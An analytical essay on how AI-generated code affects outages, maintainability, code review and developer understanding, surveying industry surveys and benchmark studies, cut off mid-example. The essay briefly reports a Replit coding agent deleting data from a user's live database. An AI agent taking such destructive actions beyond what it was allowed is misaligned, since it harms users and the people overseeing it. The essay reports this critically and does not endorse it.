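In a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders, 81% said that their organisation had experienced a production incident or outage "linked to its use of AI-coding tools" in the previous six months. Undo, which sells debugging tools, ran the survey in July and August, and the trade publication LeadDev reported the results in October 2026 in *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). All the respondents worked on complex, mission-critical software at large American and British companies.

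That is a much weaker claim than the headline. An incident isn't necessarily an outage, and AI tools can be linked to one without having written the faulty code. In the same survey, 93% said an AI hallucination had led to an incorrect diagnosis of a problem, so AI tools can play a part in an incident that began with something else. The leaders decided for themselves what counted as linked, and the survey did not check their answers against technical investigations.

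A yes-or-no question about a whole organisation also produces high numbers easily. Suppose a large company has 80 incidents of all sizes in six months, and AI plays a part in 2% of them. The chance of at least one AI-linked incident is

1 − 0.98⁸⁰ ≈ 80%.

The survey's 81% is therefore compatible with AI being involved in very few incidents, or in most of them.

Similar surveys have the same weakness, and the companies behind them also sell tools for checking or monitoring code. Qodo's *89% of Enterprise Engineering Teams Have Experienced an AI-Generated Code Incident* covers 500 American engineers and engineering leaders. One in four reported a complete outage "directly caused by AI-generated code". This is a stronger claim than Undo's, but it still rests on the respondents' judgement.

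New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026) is a little more informative because its respondents made a comparison. Of 200 technology decision-makers in the United States, 78% reported more incidents once AI-generated code shipped, although most rated such code above human code at review. But incidents could still have risen simply because teams were shipping more code.

### What official accounts blame

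Official accounts that tie a failure to AI are rare, and the best-known ones concern an agent's actions or advice more than code it wrote. The clearest comes from Replit, a company that lets people build applications by describing them. Hall recounts that Replit acknowledged in 2025 that its agent had deleted data from a user's application database. The company had not sufficiently separated development data from the live application's data. It restored the deleted data and made separate databases the default.

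Amazon's case is more contested. In March 2026, its managers met to discuss a series of outages on its shopping site. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but somebody deleted the reference before the meeting, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fortune (2026). Amazon replied publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that one incident, it said, an engineer had followed bad advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The Financial Times had also linked an interruption in Amazon's cloud business to the company's Kiro coding tool, but Amazon blames misconfigured access controls for the interruption.

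Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. Amazon sells AI tools and has an interest in clearing them of blame, but it has the records. The deleted phrase is evidence that somebody inside the company suspected AI, though "GenAI-assisted changes" could mean anything from a whole generated feature to one suggestion that an engineer then rewrote.

### Why most outages cannot be attributed

In November 2026, seven large organisations had major outages within five days, and people quickly offered conflicting explanations. *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (Allen, 2026) presents an expert's argument that companies had replaced experienced developers with generated code. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that banks and the National Security Agency blamed hurried repairs to security flaws that AI had found. In those cases AI contributed by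 finding the flaws, whether or not it also wrote the repairs. *Why is Everything Breaking?* (Hanna and Muldowney) reports that the Federal Aviation Administration grounded departures across the country on 13 November, and that officials finally blamed newly installed fibre-optic cable.

Even a full investigation may not identify the role of generated code. An engineer may edit what an agent wrote, and a colleague may approve it. A fault in the code may then cause no trouble for months, as Microsoft's did, until an unusual load exposes it. The failure then has several causes, and removing any one might have prevented it. Companies also tend to publish the mechanism of a failure, such as a race condition, without saying who or what wrote the faulty line.

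Counting outages that involve AI-written code would not be enough either. If AI writes most new code, it will feature in most failures of new code even if it is exactly as reliable as people. A fair comparison needs the share of changes that AI wrote, *s*, and the share of failures traced to those changes, *f*. The failure rate of AI-written changes relative to human ones is then

[*f* / (1 − *f*)] / [*s* / (1 − *s*)].

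If AI writes 75% of changes and accounts for 75% of failures, AI-written changes fail as often as human-written ones. If it accounts for 80% of failures, its changes fail about 1.3 times as often, and at 90%, three times as often. A company would still have to allow for differences in the difficulty of the work, but it could start by recording whether AI or a person wrote each change and tracing each failure to the change that caused it.

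## How generated code holds up when it is changed

A team learns how maintainable its code is when someone has to change it. Researchers can test this by having developers or agents make the same change to versions of a program that behave alike, then comparing how long the change takes or how often it succeeds. Such an experiment directly measures the interest on a version's technical debt, the *i* in the earlier inequality, as the extra effort needed to change that version.

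Three research groups have studied what happens when generated code is changed, and their results seem to disagree. Agents that kept extending their own programs left most of them more tangled. Agents also failed somewhat more often when they built on agent-written code than on human-written code. But developers who took over code that others had written with an AI assistant did about as well as those who took over code written without one.

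### Agents extending their own programs

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 programming problems for *SlopCodeBench* and divided each into three to eight stages, called checkpoints, with 196 in total. An AI agent starts each problem with an empty folder. At each later checkpoint it receives a new specification and its own earlier code, but not the conversation in which it wrote that code, so it has to work out from the files what it did before.

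In one problem, the agent builds a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by the structure of the code, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through its first version will have a lot to rewrite when the other languages are added. The specifications describe only the commands and the expected output, so the agent chooses the internal structure. It never sees the tests.

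The benchmark reports three success rates. The strict rate counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes every test, including those from earlier checkpoints. The isolated rate leaves out the earlier tests, and the core rate covers only behaviour that the specification mentions or shows. None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 had the best strict rate, 14.8% (29 of the 196 checkpoints). Its isolated rate was 28.1% and its core rate was 66.8%.

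The strict rate is a harsh measure because one early mistake can make an agent fail every later checkpoint. The researchers had also dropped any problem that leading agents could solve in one go, so the low scores partly reflect how the problems were chosen.

### Mass and erosion

Orlanski and colleagues also measured what happened to the structure of the code. Their measure starts from cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which is usually one plus the number of branches. Each function has a mass:

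mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code).

The square root makes branching count for more than length. Erosion is the share of a program's total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10. Take a program with three functions:

| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100 | 20 × 10 = 200 |
| B | 5 | 16 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| C | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only function A has a complexity above 10, so erosion is 200 / 240 ≈ 0.83.

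Suppose somebody splits A into four functions of 25 lines each, with complexities of 6, 6, 6 and 5. No function is now above 10, so erosion falls to zero. This is an improvement if each function does one understandable job. If somebody has merely cut A at every 25th line, erosion still falls to zero, but the program is no easier to change.

The benchmark's clearest example comes from Claude Opus 4.7, which built a command-line tool called forge over eight checkpoints. Its main function began with 38 lines and a complexity of 13, and used a standard Python library to read the options a user types. By the last checkpoint, the function had 240 lines and a complexity of 92, so its mass had grown from about 80 to about 1,425. The agent had replaced the library with a hand-written loop that handled seven options, each in two nearly identical branches, one for `--role admin` and one for `--role=admin`.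 Adding an eighth option this way would take two more branches, while the library would need about one line.

Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 went from 3.6 to 23.7, partly because longer programs have more functions of every kind. Erosion is a share, so it does not rise just because a program gets longer. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicates or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs, and nearly all of the increase came from duplication. In a blog post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski says that Claude Opus 4.6 tends to copy and paste and GPT-5.3 Codex tends to pile up abstractions, though both wrote oversized functions.

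### Agents' programs and human repositories

For comparison, the researchers applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from the history of each.

| | Agents | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

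The jobs were different, so the twofold difference in average erosion does not show that agents do the same job half as well. A small command-line tool tends to have much of its decision logic in one place, while a large library has it spread over thousands of functions. The list of wasteful patterns was partly based on habits seen in agents' code, which biases the verbosity comparison against agents. The agents' instructions also gave them no reason to keep the code well structured. The instructions were to satisfy the specification completely, followed by the sentence "That is all you need to do."

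The faster rise in erosion is harder to explain away, although the steps being compared are not equivalent. An agent's step is a checkpoint that adds a whole feature, while a repository's step is the gap between two sampled commits, which might contain one small edit or months of work.

### Asking for cleaner code

Three GPT models repeated the benchmark with two other prompts. The anti-slop prompt told the agent to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting, needless checks and similar faults. The plan-first prompt told it to plan before writing code and refactor afterwards. The erosion figures are averages over all checkpoints.

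| Model | Erosion: plain | Erosion: anti-slop | Erosion: plan-first | Strict: plain | Strict: anti-slop | Strict: plan-first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 10.7% | 9.2% | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 14.8% | 9.2% | 8.2% |

Both prompts made the initial code cleaner, but in most cases quality then declined about as fast as it did without them. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt ended with cleaner code than it had started with. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by about 12% on average.

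With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 averaged less erosion than the human repositories. A good part of the gap between agents and people in the main experiment therefore probably comes from the instructions the agents were given. But the prompt names many of the things the measures count, so the lower figures partly show that agents can follow specific instructions.

The loss of correctness is less certain. By the strict measure, GPT-5.5 passed 29 checkpoints without the anti-slop prompt and 18 with it. But the table compares single runs, and mistakes carry over to later checkpoints, so a few early mistakes could account for much of the drop.

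### Scores of newer models

Later models have barely raised the strict rate. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard run by a company that helped to fund the benchmark, listed these results in late November 2026, among others:

| Model and reasoning effort | Strict rate | Erosion | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | $1.33 |
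| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | $4.17 |

The core rate has improved more, to 74% for Claude Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Newer agents more often build what the specification explicitly requires, but they still miss some unstated case or break something from an earlier checkpoint. Some hidden tests may check for details that the specifications leave open, as in the SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI audited. That would lower every model's strict rate, but only a similar audit could show whether it is happening here.

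For both models that appear twice in the table, the run with more reasoning had less erosion and cost three to four times as much. None of these runs had erosion as low as the human average. The leaderboard did not yet include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Whether erosion makes the next change harder

Erosion matters mainly if it makes code harder to extend. Orlanski and colleagues checked how well the state of a program at one checkpoint predicted what happened at the next. The figures are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

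| Measured now | Next checkpoint's pass rate | Next checkpoint's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion was almost no help in predicting whether the next change would succeed, and helped only slightly in predicting its cost. Program length predicted both better. Changing the complexity threshold or how the formula counts length made little difference.

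The share of checkpoints that passed the core tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end. The agents' earlier code may have caused this drop, but later checkpoints may also be harder, and any program with more features has more ways to go wrong. To separate these explanations, the same agent would have to attempt the same late change twice, once on its own code and once on somebody else's.

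### The same change on human and agent code

Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, ran almost the same experiment, but with only one later change. Their method, CodeThread, turns an ordinary benchmark task into two steps. They take a project as it stood before a fix, delete the bodies of the functions that the fix changes, and ask an agent to rewrite them from a description. They keep the agent's version only if it passes the tests of existing behaviour and does not already solve the original task. The agent then attempts that task twice, once starting from the human code and once from its own.

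The two starting points differ only in who wrote a few functions. Both have passed the same tests, and the agent, the request and the final tests are the same. The researchers applied the method to four benchmarks and compared the models on the 406 tasks for which all four models had produced a usable first step. The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on its own code.

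| Benchmark | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM 4.7 | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

Agents did worse on their own code in 12 of the 16 comparisons, but several comparisons include very few tasks. FeatBench contributes only 16 tasks, so Claude's gain of 6.2 points there comes from a single task, and each difference in the Multilingual row is also one task. The largest drop is better supported, since GLM 4.7 solved 34 fewer of the 259 tasks on SWE-Bench Pro.

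Across all 406 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiniMax M2.5 each solved 25 fewer on their own code than on human code, GLM 4.7 solved 39 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number on both. The four models' combined success rate fell from about 51% on human code to 46% on their own. The average drop was about 8 percentage points on refactoring tasks (reorganising code without changing what it does), 6 on new features and 4 on bug fixes.

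Each agent attempted each task only once from each starting point, and agents often succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. But chance should favour both starting points equally. Across the full set of tasks, agents succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other in 454 cases, and in 64.3% of these the success came from the human code, which is too far from an even split to be luck.

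Part of the five-point gap may reflect advantages the human code had besides being easier to maintain. People wrote the problem reports about how the human code behaved, and developers wrote the final tests to check a fix built on top of it. The agents may also have recognised the human code. Earlier models could reproduce parts of SWE-bench from memory, and a project's original functions are more likely to be in a model's training data than a version the model has just written.

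### Small differences in behaviour

Patel and colleagues then looked for what explained the split results. They compared the human and agent versions on cyclomatic complexity, on a related measure that penalises nesting, and on two measures of size. None of these, measured at the first step, helped predict which version the agent would manage to extend. This agrees with the weak correlations for erosion in SlopCodeBench.

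A better clue was whether the agent's functions treated bad input or errors differently from the human ones. Here is a simplified illustration. Suppose the human version reads a setting like this:

```python
def get_timeout(config):
    return config.timeout
```

The agent writes it more cautiously:

```python
def get_timeout(config):
    return getattr(config, "timeout", None)
```

If the setting exists, both return it, and tests that always supply it will pass. If it is missing, the human version raises an error, while the agent's version quietly returns `None`. Now somebody adds a feature that is meant to fall back to 30 seconds:

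```python
try:
    seconds = get_timeout(config)
except AttributeError:
    seconds = 30
```

This works with the human code, but the agent's code never raises the error, so `seconds` becomes `None`, which makes many Python libraries wait forever. The agent's function is as short and simple as the original, so no measure of complexity would flag it.

When a language model judge found a difference of this kind, the odds that the human code would win were 1.83 times higher than otherwise, which would raise an even chance to about 65%. A second judge model gave a similar figure, 1.70. The human code was also more likely to win on easier tasks, and when the agent had added more lines in the second step while working from its own code.

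These clues explain only a little of the variation. The judge directly traced 20.6% of the failures it examined to a difference in handling input or errors, and most of the rest have no known cause. In 85.9% of the cases it traced, the agent left the altered behaviour in place when it made the second change, so later work would have inherited it.

### Developers taking over AI-assisted code

The third experiment used people instead of an agent. For *Echoes of AI* (2025), Borg, Hewett and colleagues recruited 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, to work on a small Java recipe-search web application. They had set out their hypotheses and methods beforehand in *Does Co-Development with AI Assistants Lead to More Maintainable Code?* (2024), which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

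In the first phase, developers added a feature and fixed a fault, with or without an AI assistant. The median time was 30.7% shorter for those who used one. But the researchers had assigned people largely by how they preferred to work, so the groups differed in other ways. For example, the unassisted group had more advanced Java programmers.

The second phase was a randomised trial. Seventy-five new developers each received another developer's finished code, chosen at random, and extended it so that users could also search recipes by cost. None was allowed to use AI.

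| Result of the second phase | AI-assisted code | Unassisted code | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Average CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Average self-rated productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

The *p* column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the origin of the code had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when *p* is below 0.05, and none of these values is close to that. CodeHealth is a score from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. It falls when a tool finds code smells, which are patterns that do not break a program but tend to make it harder to change.

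The results for code smells were mixed. Developers who took over AI-assisted code more often made an already complex method worse (55% of solutions against 31%), but they more often removed one too (20% against 9%). They introduced more long, compound conditions and fewer functions that pass around many separate numbers and strings. In the first phase, AI users were better at simplifying the awkward search function at the centre of the task, but more likely to duplicate code.

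Finding no significant difference does not establish that there is none. The second phase had 75 participants instead of the planned 128, enough to detect a large effect reliably but not a moderate one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in median time runs from 90 minutes faster on AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower. The timings were also imprecise, because about half of all participants took breaks and many estimated their hours afterwards. Only a third of the people assigned to the second phase submitted a valid solution, and a comparison of those who finished cannot show whether one kind of code made more people give up.

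The data come from October 2024 to January 2025, before coding agents were common. No participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent, although a few came close. One of these added 10,788 lines, about nine tenths of which were comments, tests and a large styling library, and got the second-highest CodeHealth score of the first phase. The score is an average over files, so it can stay high even as a codebase becomes bloated. Borg and colleagues identify such bloat as a future risk, along with what they call cognitive debt, in which developers gradually lose their understanding of the systems they maintain.

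### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| Study | Who wrote the first version | Later changes | Who made them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlanski and colleagues | An agent alone | 2 to 7 | The same agent |
| Patel and colleagues | An agent alone, or people | 1 | The same agent in both cases |
| Borg and colleagues | A developer, with or without an AI assistant | 1 | Another developer, without AI |

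The two findings may not conflict. A trial with 75 people would almost certainly fail to detect a difference as small as that between 51% and 46%. If the next developer needed a few per cent more time to work on AI-assisted code, the recipe experiment would most likely have produced the same result.

**Supervision.** The developers in the recipe experiment were mostly experienced, and they chose what to accept from their assistants. One with 30 years' experience reported constantly reminding the assistant to follow current best practice, and found that pointing out poor code was enough to get better code. In SlopCodeBench, nobody read the code between checkpoints. The prompt experiment suggests that even a standing list of instructions changes the result a good deal, and a reviewer can also respond to the code the agent writes. Supervision probably accounts for much of the contrast, but none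 of the studies varied it while keeping everything else the same.

**Size of the task.** The recipe application had about 2,500 lines, and the typical developer added fewer than 100 in the second phase. Several developers called the task simple, and one said it needed fewer than ten lines. Poor structure can hardly slow down a change that small. The CodeThread results are consistent with this. Losses were larger on SWE-Bench Pro, where the original fixes touch about 11 functions on average, than on SWE-bench Verified, where they touch fewer than two. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

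Experiments with a single later change cannot detect a slow decline in code quality, whoever makes the change. In SlopCodeBench, erosion rose by about 0.026 per checkpoint, which after one change would be too small to distinguish from noise. At the same rate, the increase after seven changes would be about 0.18, more than half the average erosion in human repositories. Evidence over longer periods has to come from real projects, such as the 806 in a study cited by Borg and colleagues, where code complexity rose after developers adopted the AI coding tool Cursor.

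Agents and people may have difficulty with different things when they change code. A developer who sees a function return `None` for a missing setting may find it odd and ask a colleague or fix it, whereas the agents in CodeThread usually left such behaviour alone. A 240-line function that would exhaust a person may be much less of a problem for an agent, which would fit the weak link between erosion and success. If so, measures designed for human readers will be a poor guide to what agents find hard.

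The table does not cover the common case in which a person has to change code that an agent wrote alone, as when a developer is called in to repair a vibe-coded product. Patel and colleagues considered testing this case but decided that recruiting enough developers was beyond the scope of their study. *Echoes of AI* did not test it either, because every piece of code in that experiment had an author who had worked on it for hours and could probably have explained it.

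## How flaws pass review and stay in repositories

Before a team merges a change, someone other than its author normally reviews the code. This review is often the last chance to catch a fault that the tests missed before it reaches users. The critics' fourth premise is that reviewers miss many of the faults in generated code, and that these faults then stay in the codebase. Reviewers might have too much to read or trust the code too readily, or nobody on the team might understand the code well enough to see what is wrong.

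### More code for the same reviewers

An agent can write a change in minutes, but a person still needs time to read it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Half of them said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said that pull requests had grown in size. These increases multiply. If there are 25% more pull requests and each is 20% longer (a figure chosen only for illustration), reviewers have

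1.25 × 1.2 = 1.5

times as much to read. Review capacity was the biggest bottleneck in software delivery for 45% of respondents. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, likewise found that large gains in writing code had turned only partly into released software, which they attribute to human bottlenecks.

In the LeadDev survey, 82% of respondents said that developers manually review most or all generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. A reviewer who checks only that won't catch flaws that the tests miss. Only 26% were very confident that they understood generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

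CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and has an interest in showing that human reviewers cannot keep up. People also skimmed long pull requests before AI, and the reported results include no comparable figure for human-written code. Only 22% of respondents said their organisation tracks defects that reach production, so few companies could answer the question from their own records.

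*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) describes similar pressures at a large software company, based on 24 interviews and 2,590 survey responses. Reviewers there faced more and larger pull requests, and authors who took too little responsibility for what they submitted. Developers who used AI to help review code did not report less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and the most overloaded reviewers may be the most eager to try AI, which would hide some of its benefit.

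Nearly half of LeadDev's respondents (47%) said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. An agent that failed to handle malicious files when writing an importer may also miss that flaw when reviewing it. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) covers 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. Developers in those projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human reviewers. The adopted AI suggestions were associated with larger increases in code size and complexity than the adopted human ones.

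### Do reviewers trust generated code too much?

The worry about over-trust predates coding agents. An early source is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry and colleagues, 2022). *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) cites it, along with work by Sabouri and colleagues, as evidence that developers trust generated code too much and accept it without proper checks. But Sabouri and colleagues also found that developers kept only 52% of AI suggestions after review. These findings can both be true, since developers who reject about half the suggestions may still accept the rest too readily.

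Newer evidence suggests that reviewers check code differently when they know a language model wrote it. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), Tang and colleagues told some of 28 participants that a language model had written the code they were given. Disclosure increased some kinds of checking and improved performance. If that holds more widely, teams could gain some scrutiny with little effort by labelling generated code.

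In the 300 open-source projects, human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have been warier, or the code may have needed more correction, but they were not simply approving it without scrutiny. METR's maintainers also rejected a large share of patches that had passed their tests. Nobody has measured well how often a busy reviewer approves a faulty change in ordinary work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on how reviewers turn their concerns about AI-authored pull requests into decisions. Reviewers probably miss some faults because they trust the code too much, but a shortage of time would cause many of the same misses.

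### Cognitive debt

A reviewer who is unsure about a change can usually ask its author why it works that way. This helps less if the author accepted the code from an agent without working that out. Writing even messy code by hand gives a developer at least a partial mental model of it, which accepting the same code from an agent may not. The result is the cognitive debt that Borg and colleagues warned of. Unlike technical debt, which is in the code, cognitive debt is in what people know about the code. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026), by the software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey, treats it as a loss of understanding across a whole team rather than only in one developer.

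A developer who had typed all three scattered copies of the lookup query would probably remember them when the query had to change. If the agent wrote them and the developer only glanced at each, the team has to search for the copies and may not know they exist.

Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, reviewed 76 blog posts, company articles and other accounts by practitioners. They define cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a person or team has and the understanding their work requires. By this definition, a developer who does not understand a module adds no debt to the team if a colleague understands it, or if nobody will need to change or explain it. The practitioners report harder debugging, scattered knowledge and lower productivity, and say that the debt can build up unnoticed while the code works and passes its tests. The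 review collects opinions and experiences and does not estimate how common these problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues also point out that programmers have always copied code and used libraries they did not fully understand, so AI mainly changes the speed and scale of the problem.

### Hunting for planted bugs

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured the loss of understanding in 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short Java method by hand and another with a chatbot, and read the description of a third task without solving it. The tasks were to remove the last line break from a text, calculate grades and calculate invoices. Both of a participant's solutions had to pass the researchers' tests. The experimenter then planted bugs, for example by changing a plus to a minus or an "else if"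 to an "if", and the participant looked for them without running the code. Participants did not know beforehand that they would have to look for bugs.

| | Written by hand | Written with the chatbot | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average time | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Found bugs that participants recognised from memory | 59.3% | 34.3% | – |

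The times in the last column are not exactly comparable, because the methods that participants had written, with or without help, contained four bugs each and the unseen ones contained five. After adjustment for experience and other differences, participants took about 22% less time per bug in handwritten code than in code from the chatbot (*p* = 0.043). They still did much better on the chatbot's code than on unseen code, so they had learned something about it from prompting and fitting the pieces together.

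The chatbot cut average programming time from nearly 25 minutes to under 15, but participants did not use the saved time to check more. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described the approach as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self." Screen recordings showed that participants ran the program and its tests about as often with the chatbot as without it.

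These figures allow a rough estimate of what review loses. Suppose an author and a reviewer both look for a bug, and neither's success affects the other's. The chance that both miss it is then the product of their separate chances. The reviewer has never seen the code, so by the experiment's figures misses 33.1% of bugs. The author's chance depends on how the code came about:

| How the code was written | Author misses | Both miss |
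|---|---|---|
| By hand | 11.5% | 4% |
| With the chatbot | 20.0% | 7% |
| By an agent, and the author never read it | 33.1% | 11% |

The absolute numbers mean little, because these participants knew there were bugs to find and had only a short method to search. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to generated code. Participants could spot many planted bugs in code they had written by hand because the line no longer matched what they remembered writing. A real bug matches the author's memory, because the author wrote it that way. Having written the code by hand therefore probably helps less at the first review than it does later, when someone else's change has broken the code.

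Participants in the experiment used a 32-billion-parameter open model through a chat window, on tasks that took minutes. Several expected the gap in understanding to grow with the size of the program. Those who copied more of the model's code, and more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find each bug.

### Agents, chatbots and learning

Coding agents leave people with even less to do than chatbots do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a website for a variant of noughts and crosses under a time limit, and scored their work with a hidden rubric. For an unusual comparison, they randomly assigned each student either an agent that edited the student's files or a chatbot that could not see the code and gave only generic snippets of up to five lines.

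People who used the agent finished sooner and met more of the requirements, but they then scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on twelve questions about their own code, which is conventionally a large effect. The questions covered which functions the code contained and what would happen if a given line changed. With the agent, novices submitted code as accurate as experts' code but understood it less well, so it was no longer possible to judge from the quality of a submission who could maintain it.

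The students then had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it did slightly better because they started from more complete websites. Once the researchers adjusted for how complete the first version was, the agent's users did worse. This adjusted result needs care because the agent produced the more complete versions, and a team would keep that benefit. A student who cannot explain their working website may still be better placed to make the next small change than one who understands a broken website.

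Reviewers have to be able to recognise bad code, so it matters whether people learn a skill while AI helps them. Anthropic's trial of January 2026, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), tested this with 52 mostly junior software engineers, who completed two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them knew. Participants knew that a quiz would follow, which favoured careful work, but the instructions also encouraged them to be quick. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, and the largest gap was in debugging. The assistant saved about two minutes, which was not statistically significant.

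Anthropic's summary of the trial also breaks down the AI group by how they used the assistant. Four people who delegated all the coding finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, and scored 39%. Four who kept asking the assistant to fix errors took 31 minutes and scored 24%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%, close to the average without AI. Two who generated the code and then questioned the assistant about it scored 86%. These groups are tiny and people chose their own approach, so the differences may be due as much to the people as to their approach. Still, the results suggest that AI assistance doesn't have to reduce understanding.

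However, Oertel and colleagues cite a 21-participant experiment by Alakmeh and colleagues that found no major difference in comprehension between people with and without AI, although those who let the AI direct the work struggled to explain it. All these studies tested people within hours. None followed a team long enough to show whether its members catch up on the code they skipped, or whether they forget handwritten code just as thoroughly after a year.

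### Tracking faults in 6,299 repositories

Liu and colleagues used the public history of real projects to study what happens to faults after they get past a reviewer. They searched GitHub activity from January 2024 to March 2026 for commits (recorded changes) with an explicit AI label, such as an agent's account name or a line crediting it as co-author. They kept only commits made with GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin, in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). This left 302,579 commits in 6,299 repositories.

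For each commit, they ran static analysis on every changed production file immediately before and after the commit. Pylint checked Python, ESLint checked JavaScript and TypeScript, and Semgrep looked for security weaknesses. They counted a warning as an issue added by the commit if it appeared only in the later version and on a line the commit had changed. If a warning disappeared, they counted it as removed.

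| Type of issue | Added | Removed | Commits that added at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code smells | 432,748 | 439,817 | 8.5% |
| Correctness issues | 28,931 | fewer than added | 0.5% |
| Security issues | 22,687 | about 15,000 | 1.7% |
| All | 484,366 | | 9.1% |

Code smells made up 89.3% of the issues added. The most common was an exception handler that catches every kind of error, which can hide a failure from whoever has to diagnose it. Unused variables and arguments were next. Undefined variables accounted for more than 80% of the correctness issues.

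The tools detected no new issues in about 91% of the commits. The other 27,677 added an average of 17.5 detected issues each. The share of commits with new detected issues ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini, but people may use the assistants for different jobs, so these figures do not measure their relative quality.

The balance of added and removed issues is as important as the total. AI commits removed 7,069 more smells than they added, which means that on this measure they left the code very slightly cleaner. They also added about 1.5 times as many security issues as they removed, an excess of roughly 7,500. In number, the two differences nearly cancel out. In consequence they don't, because an unused variable costs a reader a few seconds, while an unsafe file path can let an attacker read private files. (Many of the security warnings concern risky patterns that nobody can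 exploit yet.)

The counting rules may make the AI commits look slightly better than they are. If a commit deletes the only line that uses an imported package, the import becomes unnecessary, but the new warning does not count as added because the import is on a line the commit did not touch. If a commit instead starts using a previously unused import, the old warning disappears and counts as removed. The surplus in smells is only 1.6%, so a small bias of this kind could change its sign. It is safer to conclude that AI commits added and removed about equal numbers of smells.

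### An undefined variable in Firecrawl

One of the correctness issues was in Firecrawl, a popular tool for collecting web pages. According to its title, a commit by the agent Devin was meant to undo accidental changes to how the code handled a `cache` parameter. In simplified form, one method came out like this:

```python
async def generate_llms_text(self, url, max_urls=None):
    return await self.async_generate_llms_text(
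        url,
        max_urls=max_urls,
        cache=cache,
    )
```

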